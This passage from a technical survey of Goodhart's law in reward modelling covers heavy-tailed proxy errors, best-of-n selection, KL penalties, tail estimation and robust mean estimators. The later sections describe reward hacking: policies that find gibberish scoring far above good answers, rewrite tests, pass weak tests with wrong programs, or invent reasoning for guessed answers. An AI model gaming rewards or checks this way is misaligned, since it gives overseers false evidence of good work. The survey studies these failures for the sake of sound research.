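as $n$ grows. For normal errors, $\psi(x) = x/\sigma^2$ has no limit, and selection ends up with the best responses available. Laplace errors, whose density falls as $e^{-|x|/b}$ on both sides of zero, have a constant slope of $1/b$. Utility then levels off at $m(1/b)$, above the average but below the maximum. For power laws, lognormals and Weibull tails with a shape parameter below 1, the slope falls to zero and selection returns to the base policy's average, $m(0)$.

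The table applies the exact formula to a case where half of all responses are good ($V = 1$) and half are bad ($V = 0$). Student's $t$ is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, which get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease.

| Score | Chance the response is good: normal error, $\sigma = 1$ | Laplace error, $b = 1$ | Student's $t$ error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
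| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under the $t$ error, a score of 2 is better evidence of quality than a score of 100, so the best number of draws can be small. For this half-and-half case, Gui and colleagues calculate an optimum of 5 draws with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five.

Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors causes the return to the average. If most errors are normal and a fraction $\eta$ come from a power law, nearly all of the most extreme scores come from the power law, and the hazard slope still goes to zero. A smaller $\eta$ only delays the decline. The power-law errors change the average utility of best-of-n by at most $n\eta$ times the range of utility, so if one response in a million has such an error, the effect on best-of-100 is at most 0.01% of the range. A team that tested only up to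 $n = 100$ would see utility rise with $n$ and could not tell that it eventually falls.

### The synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues checked the theory on simulated scores. In their main experiment, true utility was uniform with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They tested nine kinds of error at each of six levels of correlation between score and utility, from 0.5 to 0.95, then repeated these tests with binary utility and again with normal utility. Each of the 162 combinations used 20,000 simulated sets of 512 responses. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to $n = 512$ was statistically clear.

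With uniform utility, the curves turned down in 24 of the 54 combinations, namely those with $t$ errors of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations. The curves rose throughout with normal errors and never turned down with Laplace errors. The $t$ error with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy-tailed, but its curves rose up to $n = 512$. The advantage over random choice shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/\nu}$ for $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and at $n = 512$ that factor is still 0.81 for $\nu = 30$, against 0.08 for $\nu = 2.5$, so a tail that is heavy by definition can be harmless at any practical $n$.

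A better proxy delayed the downturn and made it milder. For $\nu = 2.5$, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from $n = 12$ to $n = 32$ and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility. For $\nu = 6$ at a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at $n = 128$ and the fall was 0.02 standard deviations.

Binary utility produced 28 downturns and normal utility 17. Normal utility has no upper limit, so the three-way result does not apply to it, and a few very good responses can score as high as those with large errors for longer. Theorem 5 implies that the large errors eventually dominate the selection, so some of the 31 combinations still rising at 512 would turn down later.

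### Errors that depend on quality

Independent errors are a strong assumption for a learned judge. One comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argues that an expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would completely break the usual relationship between the expert's judgment and the proposal's quality, so the errors would not resemble independent noise.

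*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to check by hand. Its "acceptability" is the true utility.

| Response | Base probability | Acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, the correlation between proxy and acceptability is 0.88, which most developers would consider good. Best-of-4 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because response 3 is then among the draws 87% of the time and is selected whenever it appears. A KL penalty would work well here, because response 3 becomes more common than response 1 only when $\beta$ is below about 0.006.

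Normal errors can produce the same reversal if their spread depends on quality. If the errors in the earlier half-and-half case have standard deviation 1 on good responses and 2 on bad ones, a response that scores 2 is good with probability 67%. That probability falls to 1.5% at a score of 5 and to about one in a trillion at 10.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version under the heading "scale beats shift". Let the error on a response of utility $v$ be normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma(v)$. The log-likelihood of a score $s$ is, up to terms that do not grow with $s$,

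$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2(v)} + \frac{s\,v}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, the $s^2$ term is the same for every response and the other term favours high utility. If $\sigma$ varies, the $s^2$ term dominates at high scores, and it depends on utility only through $\sigma$. For bounded utility and a continuous $\sigma(v)$ with a single maximum, best-of-n therefore converges to the utility level with the noisiest scores, even if that is the lowest level. A reward model could plausibly be noisiest on the worst responses, since they include a lot of strange text that was absent from its comparison data.

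Gui and colleagues tested this in 12 further combinations. When the spread grew with utility, all six curves were highest at $n = 512$. When it shrank with utility, four of the six peaked at $n$ = 4, 6, 12 and 32 and then fell. The largest fall was 1.94, more than the 1.73 between the average and maximum utility, so selection had become worse than choosing at random. Rank accuracy, which measures how well the scores order responses overall, was still 0.83 in one of the failing cases. On real response pools, the same researchers rarely found failures among the top scores.

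Removing the average error at every level of quality does not help either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote, where $V$ is standard normal and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. If every response had the variance-4 error, utility would go to infinity by Theorem 6. Here it stays bounded, because a very high score almost always comes from a response in the noisy middle range. The footnote gives the limiting utility as 0, but it should be 1, because high scores still favour the best among responses with equally noisy scores. The counterexample still holds, since the corrected limit is finite. If the noise instead affected responses with $V$ between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, well below the average of 0.

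Selecting for a high proxy score can drive average utility to minus infinity even when the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by constructing power-law errors with a slightly heavier tail on worse responses.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify failures by the correlation between proxy and true utility among the top-scoring responses. Under a *weak* Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, and under a *strong* one it becomes negative. If utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential and independent of it, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. If utility and error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

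Independent power-law errors make it negative. If the error has tail $x^{-\alpha}$ far out, responses of utility $v$ that clear a high threshold $t$ have an average score of

$$t + \frac{t - v}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Worse responses need larger errors to pass the threshold, and power-law errors exceed the required size by an average amount proportional to that size. With $\alpha = 3$ and $t = 10$, selected responses with $v = 0$ score 15 on average, and those with $v = 1$ score 14.5. For this bounded case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.99 across all responses may be too low to justify selecting more strictly than the top 14%. If utility instead follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among top scores goes to 1, and the proxy becomes more reliable under selection.

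*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and changes the definitions, so the same word can describe different outcomes in the two papers.

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (not used) | Correlation among top scores goes to zero, but average utility still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation among top scores goes to zero | Average utility stays below its maximum |
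| Strong | Correlation among top scores becomes negative | Average utility goes to its minimum |

The case of independent power-law error and bounded utility counts as strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 definition, because utility returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two dependent cases. In one, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Average utility above a high threshold $t$ is then approximately

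$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; t.$$

They assume $a > b$, which makes the coefficient positive and the outcome benign. The numerator $a + c$ is also the covariance between utility and proxy, so under joint normality a proxy that is initially positively correlated with utility never becomes harmful. The paper's conclusion that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light is too broad. The unequal-spread errors of Gui and colleagues are normal at every level of utility but still lead to the worst responses, which is possible because utility and error are not *jointly* normal.

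In the other case, $V$ is exponential with mean 1 and the error has a power-law tail, coupled so that larger errors come with lower utility. As the threshold $t$ rises, the average utility of responses scoring above it falls toward zero, the minimum, as $(x_m/t)^{\alpha}$, where $x_m$ is the smallest possible error. The fall is faster when the tail is lighter (larger $\alpha$), which Majka and El-Mhamdi present as a reversal of the usual role of heavy tails. Much of this reversal comes from measuring selection by the threshold. The share of responses above $t$ also falls as $(x_m/t)^{\alpha}$, so keeping a small top share $q$ leaves an average utility of about $q$ whatever the tail, and the coupling is what makes it low.

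### Why removing the tail is not enough

Heavy-tailed error makes selection useless when it is independent of utility and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. Selection can also fail without heavy-tailed errors. Scores in the three-response example lie between 0 and 1, and errors in the unequal-spread example are all normal, yet selection gives below-average utility in both. A method that only makes the errors light-tailed therefore rules out one cause of failure and leaves the others.

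Best-of-n shows this most plainly because, as Gui and colleagues stress, it depends only on the ranking of the scores. Suppose developers pass a heavy-tailed reward through a sigmoid. Every score is now bounded, and so is every error if true utility is bounded, but the ranking is unchanged and best-of-n returns exactly the same response as before. The new errors are light-tailed but no longer independent of utility, so the reassuring theorems do not apply to them. (Training with a KL penalty does respond to the change, since it depends on the size of the scores.)

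A hard cap is different because it creates ties. In the unequal-spread example, if all scores above 1 count as 1 and best-of-n picks at random among tied responses, about 62% of its choices are good even when $n$ is very large, whereas almost none would be without the cap. With the cap at 2, only 50% are good, which is no better than chance. The right cap depends on where bad responses begin to dominate the highest scores, and we can't determine that from the shape of the score distribution alone.

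## Whether real reward signals have heavy-tailed errors

The results on selection and the KL penalty rest on assumptions about the tail of the error. To study the tail for a real reward model, researchers score a large sample of responses and examine the highest scores. Open reward models appear to have light tails on ordinary text, but such samples contain almost nothing from the regions that training can reach, where scores can be extreme.

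The theory concerns the error $X$, but a sample of scores shows only the proxy reward $U$. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed $U$ as strong evidence of a light-tailed $X$, because otherwise $V$ and $X$ would both have to be heavy-tailed and cancel out. If $V$ is bounded, $U$ and $X$ must have similar tails, since $V$ can shift a score by only a limited amount. Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a more direct measurement, because an incorrect response has $V = 0$ and its score therefore equals $X$.

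### Estimating a tail from a sample

The usual tool for power laws is the *Hill estimator*. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $U_{(1)} \ge U_{(2)} \ge \dots$, choose a number $k$ of top scores, and compute

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{U_{(i)}}{U_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the tail falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, the estimate should be close to $1/\alpha$, with a standard error of about $\hat\xi/\sqrt{k}$. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains that a small $k$ uses only the extreme scores, where the power law fits best, but makes the estimate noisy. A large $k$ includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the power law does not hold. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a range where it is roughly constant.

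The estimator returns a positive number even when the tail is light. The table gives its expected value for 30,000 scores from a Pareto distribution with tail $x^{-5}$ and from an exponential distribution with tail $e^{-x}$. The last two columns give the expected values after adding 10 to every score.

| Top scores used | Pareto | Exponential | Pareto, plus 10 | Exponential, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
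| 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With 300 top scores, the two distributions have almost the same Hill estimate. Only the change in their estimates from row to row distinguishes them, and with 30 top scores the standard error for the Pareto distribution is already 0.04. The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero, so adding a constant to them makes no difference to the model, but it changes every estimate in the table. The Hill estimator can also miss lognormal and Weibull tails. These can be heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, but their estimates drift towards zero as the sample grows, much as an exponential tail's do.

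A *quantile plot* (or Q–Q plot) compares the whole sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted score against the value expected at that rank under the reference. The points form a straight line if the reference fits. Upward curvature at the right-hand end means that the sample has a heavier tail than the reference. With a normal reference, this curvature is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since an exponential tail also produces it. An exponential reference is more useful because it lies on the boundary between light and heavy tails. With this reference, a heavy tail makes the slope of the plot eventually grow without limit.

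A *log-survival plot* shows $-\log$ of the share of scores above $x$ as a function of $x$. Its slope at the far right estimates the limiting hazard slope, which determines whether best-of-n keeps improving, levels off or falls back to the average when errors are independent of utility. A slope that keeps rising suggests a tail like that of a normal distribution, a constant slope suggests an exponential tail, and a slope that falls towards zero suggests a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues recommend drawing this plot for low-utility responses before choosing $n$.

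### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues applied several of these methods to two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. Both had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark, but they are small and old by 2026 standards.

They first gave each model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores were skewed slightly to the right and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier on the exponential plot could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Taken literally, 0.20 would mean a power law with $\alpha = 5$, but an exponential tail can produce a similar number, as the table shows. Kwa and colleagues judged the estimate consistent with a light tail.

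Kwa and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens. Starling's scores on these sequences were skewed to the left. The normal plot was nearly straight, the exponential plot bent downwards, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. These results suggest a light tail, and Kwa and colleagues give them more weight than the random-token result because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

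Sampling is inefficient for finding extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary output averaged about −0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, or −10.1 per token. Choosing uniformly from Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give −10.4 per token, so Llama's average log-probability for this sequence was only slightly higher than that of uniform random choice.

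A policy that produced the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about

$$0.01 \times (1339.70 + \log 0.01) = 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

Its average reward would rise by $0.01 \times (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026$. (The paper writes the reward difference as 2.2377 − 0.3329, which would make the gain 0.019. Its printed result of 0.0257 is right if the base average is −0.3329, and the log-probability in its KL expression also seems to be missing a minus sign.) With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would raise the reward much more. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the sequence would be worth producing only if its reward exceeded the base average by about 134 points, and it exceeded it by 2.6.

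This is good evidence against one particular exploit but weaker evidence against exploits in general, because the calculation considers only the penalty for producing a single exact string. If thousands of variations on that string all scored highly, their combined probability could be far larger and the penalty for using them far smaller. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space of possible sequences, so they could have missed a heavy enough tail.

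Later work has mostly found the same for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. The scores of the small reward model they had trained looked close to normal, so to study training under heavy-tailed rewards, they raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, and the eighth power of a normal variable has a heavy tail of roughly the form $e^{-x^{1/4}}$.

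### How far a sample can see

A sample of 16,000 responses from the base policy will probably miss an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, since the chance of including it is 1.6%. Yet if that exploit scores 1.4 points higher than other responses, the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ produces it about half the time.

A policy that confines itself to a region with base probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the base policy. At 9.7 nats, a policy can put all of its output in a region that the base policy reaches once in 16,000 draws. At 20 nats, the region can be one that the base policy reaches once in 485 million draws, so a researcher would have to score about half a billion samples to see even one response from it. Best-of-n has the same problem, since Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of responses, however large, can rule out a decline at a larger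 $n$.

Training also changes which responses the reward model has to score. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Their method keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's internal states during training. If they are right, the error distribution under the base policy is outdated soon after training starts, even for responses that are not especially rare.

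Pooling scores from many prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. If scores are normal for every prompt but vary more on some prompts than on others, the pooled distribution has a heavier tail than any of its parts. Student's $t$, whose tail is a power law, is such a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. A heavy tail in pooled scores therefore doesn't show that any single prompt has one. This matters for GRPO because it compares responses only within a prompt.

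*Best-of-Tails* does estimate a tail for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, and the estimates varied widely between prompts. However, they estimated a different quantity from the one in the theorems. They scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assumed that the chance of a reward within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. They then estimated $\kappa$ by applying the Hill estimator to the reciprocal of the distance from the maximum.

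| $\kappa$ | Chance of a score above 0.5 | Chance of a score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | $10^{-20}$ |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 93% | 63% |

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when $\kappa$ is large, meaning that a large share of the responses score close to the maximum. By the usual definition, every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is light-tailed. Their estimates, which they use to decide how cautiously to choose among responses, show that the distribution of high scores differs between prompts, but not that reward errors have heavy tails. The estimates are approximate, because with 32 top scores out of 1,024 the standard error is about 18% of the estimate. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that distributions with several peaks can make it unreliable.

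### Are the top-scoring responses worse?

The practical concern for best-of-n is whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Researchers can test this without estimating a tail if they know the true utility of each response. Gui and colleagues did so with PPE, a public benchmark that contains 32 responses to each prompt from each of four language models. Its five tasks cover mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They tested 13 learned reward models on each task, for a total of 65 combinations.

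In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on the programming task, the four top-scoring responses had a lower share of correct answers than the full set of 32. In four of these six, limiting $n$ gave a statistically clear improvement on prompts not used to choose the limit.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best $n$ | Fall in correctness from the best $n$ to $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 percentage points |
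| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

A best $n$ of 1 means that choosing a program at random beat any use of the reward model. Nemotron's result suggests that size alone does not prevent this. Starling's result is more informative, because Kwa and colleagues had found a Starling model of the same size to be consistent with light tails. Their text was not code, so the results do not conflict, but finding light tails on one kind of text is evidently weak evidence of light tails on another.

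The spread of the top scores also did not predict where selection would fail. Gui and colleagues tested several statistics as predictors of whether limiting $n$ would help on new prompts. They rated each statistic by the probability that it ranks a case where the limit helps above one where it does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correctness of the top-scoring responses reached 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy 0.97, but a measure of tail spread that used only the scores reached 0.36. This makes sense because selection does harm when the share of correct answers is lower among the high-scoring responses than among all responses, and two reward models with identical score distributions can differ completely in that respect. The limit helped in only 9 of the 130 cases, so the comparison between the two good predictors is too uncertain to favour either.

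In a second study, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the curves showed a clear decline up to $n = 256$. When they received the answer alone, the curve for one model (Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500) peaked at $n = 4$ and then fell by 6 percentage points. The unfamiliar format may have been partly responsible, because there was no clear decline when a fixed placeholder replaced the question in the normal chat format.

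Failures were thus rare among the responses that ordinary language models write. This is encouraging for best-of-n at moderate $n$, but much less informative about reinforcement learning, because the models that wrote those responses had not been trained to exploit the reward models scoring them.

### Scores after training has searched for them

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can find meaningless token sequences that a strong open reward model scores far above good reference answers in nearly every case, although random gibberish scores below those answers. Testing random sequences, as Kwa and colleagues did with 30,000, would therefore not have revealed the problem. The high-scoring sequences must have been extremely rare under the policy before training, but they made up most of its output afterwards.

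In a follow-up on the same weakness, Zhang and colleagues standardised the rewards from training with a KL penalty, averaged $e^{tU}$ over the sampled responses for a range of $t$, and compared the result with the value for a normal distribution, $e^{t^2/2}$. The average grew faster with $t$ than the normal value, and the responses' scores from a second reward model first improved and then worsened. The faster growth shows that the upper tail became heavier than a normal distribution's, but not that it became heavy in the strict sense. An exponential tail would also exceed the normal value, as would a mixture of ordinary responses and a smaller group of high-scoring exploits.

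The mixture of exploits and honest responses seems at least as natural an explanation, and it matters for robust statistics. An estimator that discards the top 5% of scores works while exploits make up 2% of the sample. Once they make up 60%, the median is an exploit's score and the honest responses look like outliers.

### Extreme scores and false passes

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the weaknesses of a judge, or the environment that records the result. For robust estimation, it is more useful to ask whether an exploit's reward stands out from the rewards of honest responses. The meaningless sequences above received *extreme scores*, which did stand out, at least at first. The alternative is a *false pass*, in which a wrong response satisfies an automatic check and receives the same reward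 of 1 as a correct one. (Some automatic rewards have no such ceiling, for example a measured speed-up of GPU code.)

A false pass can occur when a program handles the few inputs that the tests cover and fails on all others. Wang and colleagues also describe policies that rewrite the tests, and policies that guess an answer and invent reasoning to support it. If the check covers only the final result, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation. The guess counts as a false pass only if the intended standard includes the reasoning.

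Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a task. Two are correct, one passes by exploiting a weak test, and five fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so GRPO gives each of the three passing programs an advantage of +1.29. Using the median instead of the mean as the baseline lowers it to 0, and dropping the highest and lowest reward before averaging lowers it to 0.33. Both changes affect the exploit and the two correct programs equally.

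If only the exploit passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the exploit's advantage is +2.65, so its reward does look like an outlier. But a correct program that was the only one to pass would have the same reward and advantage. A rule that discarded lone high rewards would therefore also discard the first successes on hard problems, which are the most useful examples for training the policy.

Among solutions that pass, honest ones and exploits both receive a reward of 1, so no rule based on rewards alone can tell them apart. For the same reason, a quantile plot or Hill estimate cannot detect the exploits.

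False passes can still come to make up most of a policy's responses without receiving unusual scores. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, which preserves the ratio of exploits to honest solutions. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and an exploit that the base policy uses 1% of the time.

| Task | Correct, base policy | Correct, after optimisation | Exploits, after optimisation | Pass rate, after optimisation |
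|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 10% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 99.96% |
| Harder | 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 99.6% |

The pass rates are almost identical, although the policy solves one task and mostly cheats on the other. Correctness improves on the harder task, from 0.1% to 9.1%, but with a perfect check it would have reached 96%. To tell the two tasks apart, developers need information that the reward doesn't contain, such as the results of additional tests or a reading of the programs.

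## Robust mean estimators and what they estimate

Unlike a false pass, an extreme score stands out from the other scores as long as it is rare. Researchers who want robust fine-tuning have borrowed several estimators of the mean from statistics that a few extreme scores cannot move far. These estimators are very good at recovering the mean of a distribution from a limited sample. But in fine-tuning they would estimate the mean of the proxy reward, while developers want high true utility.

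### Why the sample mean fails

Draw $n$ independent scores $U_1, \dots, U_n$ from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared error of their sample mean is $\sigma^2/n$, whatever the shape of the distribution. By this measure no estimator has a better worst case, as Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, points out. The weakness of the sample mean lies in its rare large errors. Choose a small failure probability $\delta$ and ask how large an error one must allow for, so that the estimate exceeds it with probability at most $\delta$. If the scores are normal, it is enough to allow

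$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If nothing is known except that the variance is finite, the standard tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which gives

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 samples and $\delta$ = 0.1%, the first bound is $0.12\sigma$ and the second is $1\sigma$. With $\delta$ = 0.0001%, they are $0.17\sigma$ and $32\sigma$.

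Catoni proved that the Chebyshev bound is nearly tight. In his worst case, the score is almost always 0 but rarely $\pm n\eta$, and one such value moves the sample mean by $\eta$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = \sigma$, a score of $\pm 1000\sigma$ that occurs once in a million draws makes the sample mean wrong by $\sigma$ in one sample out of every thousand.

Errors this rare matter when there are many averages to estimate. In Catoni's example, a choice among $K$ candidate models, each estimate must have failure probability $\delta/K$ for the whole comparison to be reliable. Similarly, if a training step estimates one average for each of 1,000 prompts, a one-in-a-thousand error would occur about once per step.

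An estimator is *sub-Gaussian* if it satisfies the bound for normal scores, up to a constant factor, for every distribution with finite variance. The term describes the estimator's error here, so the scores can have heavy tails. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) showed in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that for any estimator there is a distribution on which its error exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $\delta$.

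### Breakdown point and influence function

Classical robust statistics has two other measures of how far bad data can move an estimate. The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of corrupted samples that can push the estimate to infinity. Hampel introduced it in 1968, and Donoho and Huber later gave a simplified version for finite samples, according to Davies and Gather (2005). One bad value added to $N$ good ones can ruin the sample mean, so its breakdown point is $1/(N+1)$, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes as the worst possible. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, the best possible for an estimator that shifts along with the data. (An estimator that always answers 0 never breaks down, but it is useless.)

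A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite. If an adversary replaces 40% of a normal sample with enormous values, the median moves to the 83rd percentile of the remaining data, almost one standard deviation too high. The Huber estimator, described below, has a breakdown point of 1/2, but the error bound in *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) covers only samples with at most one-eighth outliers.

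The *influence function* describes the effect of a single additional value. Let $T(P)$ be the estimator's value on a distribution $P$, and let $\Delta_u$ be the distribution that always returns $u$. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(u) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon \Delta_u\big) - T(P)}{\epsilon}.$$

The influence function of the mean is $u - \mu$, which grows without limit as $u$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is +1.25 for every $u$ above zero and −1.25 for every $u$ below, so a score of 10,000 has the same influence as a score of 10. An estimator has *bounded influence* if its influence function stays within fixed limits.

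### Four estimators

The *trimmed mean* drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest scores and averages the rest. With $k = 0$ it is the sample mean, and with the largest possible $k$ it is the median. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) prove in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that it is sub-Gaussian when $k$ is $\log(4/\delta)$, rounded up. For $\delta$ = 0.1% this means dropping nine scores at each end. The number does not depend on the sample size, so the trimmed share goes to zero as the sample grows.

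*Median-of-means* divides the scores into $k$ blocks of $m$ scores each, averages every block, and returns the median of the block averages. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, gives a short proof that it works. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ of $\mu$ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, and the probability of that is at most $e^{-k/8}$. Taking $k = 8\log(1/\delta)$, rounded up, gives an error of at most

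$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

*Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) explains that there should be at least twice as many blocks as outliers, because an outlier can corrupt the block that contains it. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) accordingly gives a breakdown point of at least $k/2n$.

Median-of-means also works when the variance is infinite. If the scores have a finite moment of order $1+\gamma$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks as $n^{-\gamma/(1+\gamma)}$, and no estimator can guarantee a faster rate. For a Pareto tail that decays as $x^{-1.5}$, the rate is roughly $n^{-1/3}$, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as much data.

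The *Huber estimator* starts from the equation $\sum_i (U_i - m) = 0$, whose solution $m$ is the sample mean, and limits the size of each term:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi_\tau(U_i - m) = 0, \qquad \psi_\tau(z) = \max(-\tau, \min(z, \tau)).$$

A large threshold $\tau$ gives the sample mean, and the solution approaches the median as $\tau$ falls to zero. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that estimators of this form have a breakdown point of 1/2 whenever $\psi$ is bounded and never decreases.

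If the distribution is skewed, a Huber estimator with a fixed threshold $\tau$ converges to a value other than the mean. The difference shrinks as $1/\tau$, according to *A New Perspective on Robust M-Estimation* (Zhou, Bose and colleagues, 2017). The paper therefore lets $\tau$ grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and proves that the resulting estimator is sub-Gaussian. In its simulation of 10,000 samples, each of 30 values from a Student's $t$ distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom, the Huber estimate missed by more than three standard errors 28 times and the sample mean 79 times. Normally distributed estimates would do so about 27 times. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) extends the approach to regression and to errors with infinite variance, for which, again, only a slower rate is possible.

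*Catoni's estimator* replaces the sharp limit with a function that flattens gradually. It solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\!\left(\frac{U_i - m}{h}\right) = 0, \qquad \psi(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\log\!\big(1 + |z| + z^2/2\big).$$

Near zero $\psi(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, but $\psi(1000)$ is only 13. With a scale $h$ of about $\sigma\sqrt{n/(2\log(2/\delta))}$, the error is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n - 2\log(2/\delta)}}.$$

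This is nearly the bound for normal scores, and no estimator can improve on the constant 2 under the root. In Catoni's experiments, his estimators could also narrow confidence intervals by more than 25% on quite ordinary data, namely samples of 100 to 2,000 from mixtures of two or three normal distributions. However, $h$ depends on $\sigma$, which is usually unknown. Catoni gives a way to adapt to it, and Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, constructed an estimator that achieves the same constant without knowing the variance.

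The table compares the settings and guarantees for 1,000 scores.

| Estimator | Setting, $\delta$ = 0.1% | Guaranteed error | Setting, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | none | $1.00\sigma$ | none | $31.6\sigma$ |
| Trimmed mean | drop 9 at each end | $1.63\sigma$ | drop 16 at each end | $2.07\sigma$ |
| Median-of-means | 56 blocks | $0.47\sigma$ | 111 blocks | $0.66\sigma$ |
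| Huber | $\tau = 10.1\sigma$ | no explicit constant | $\tau = 7.7\sigma$ | no explicit constant |
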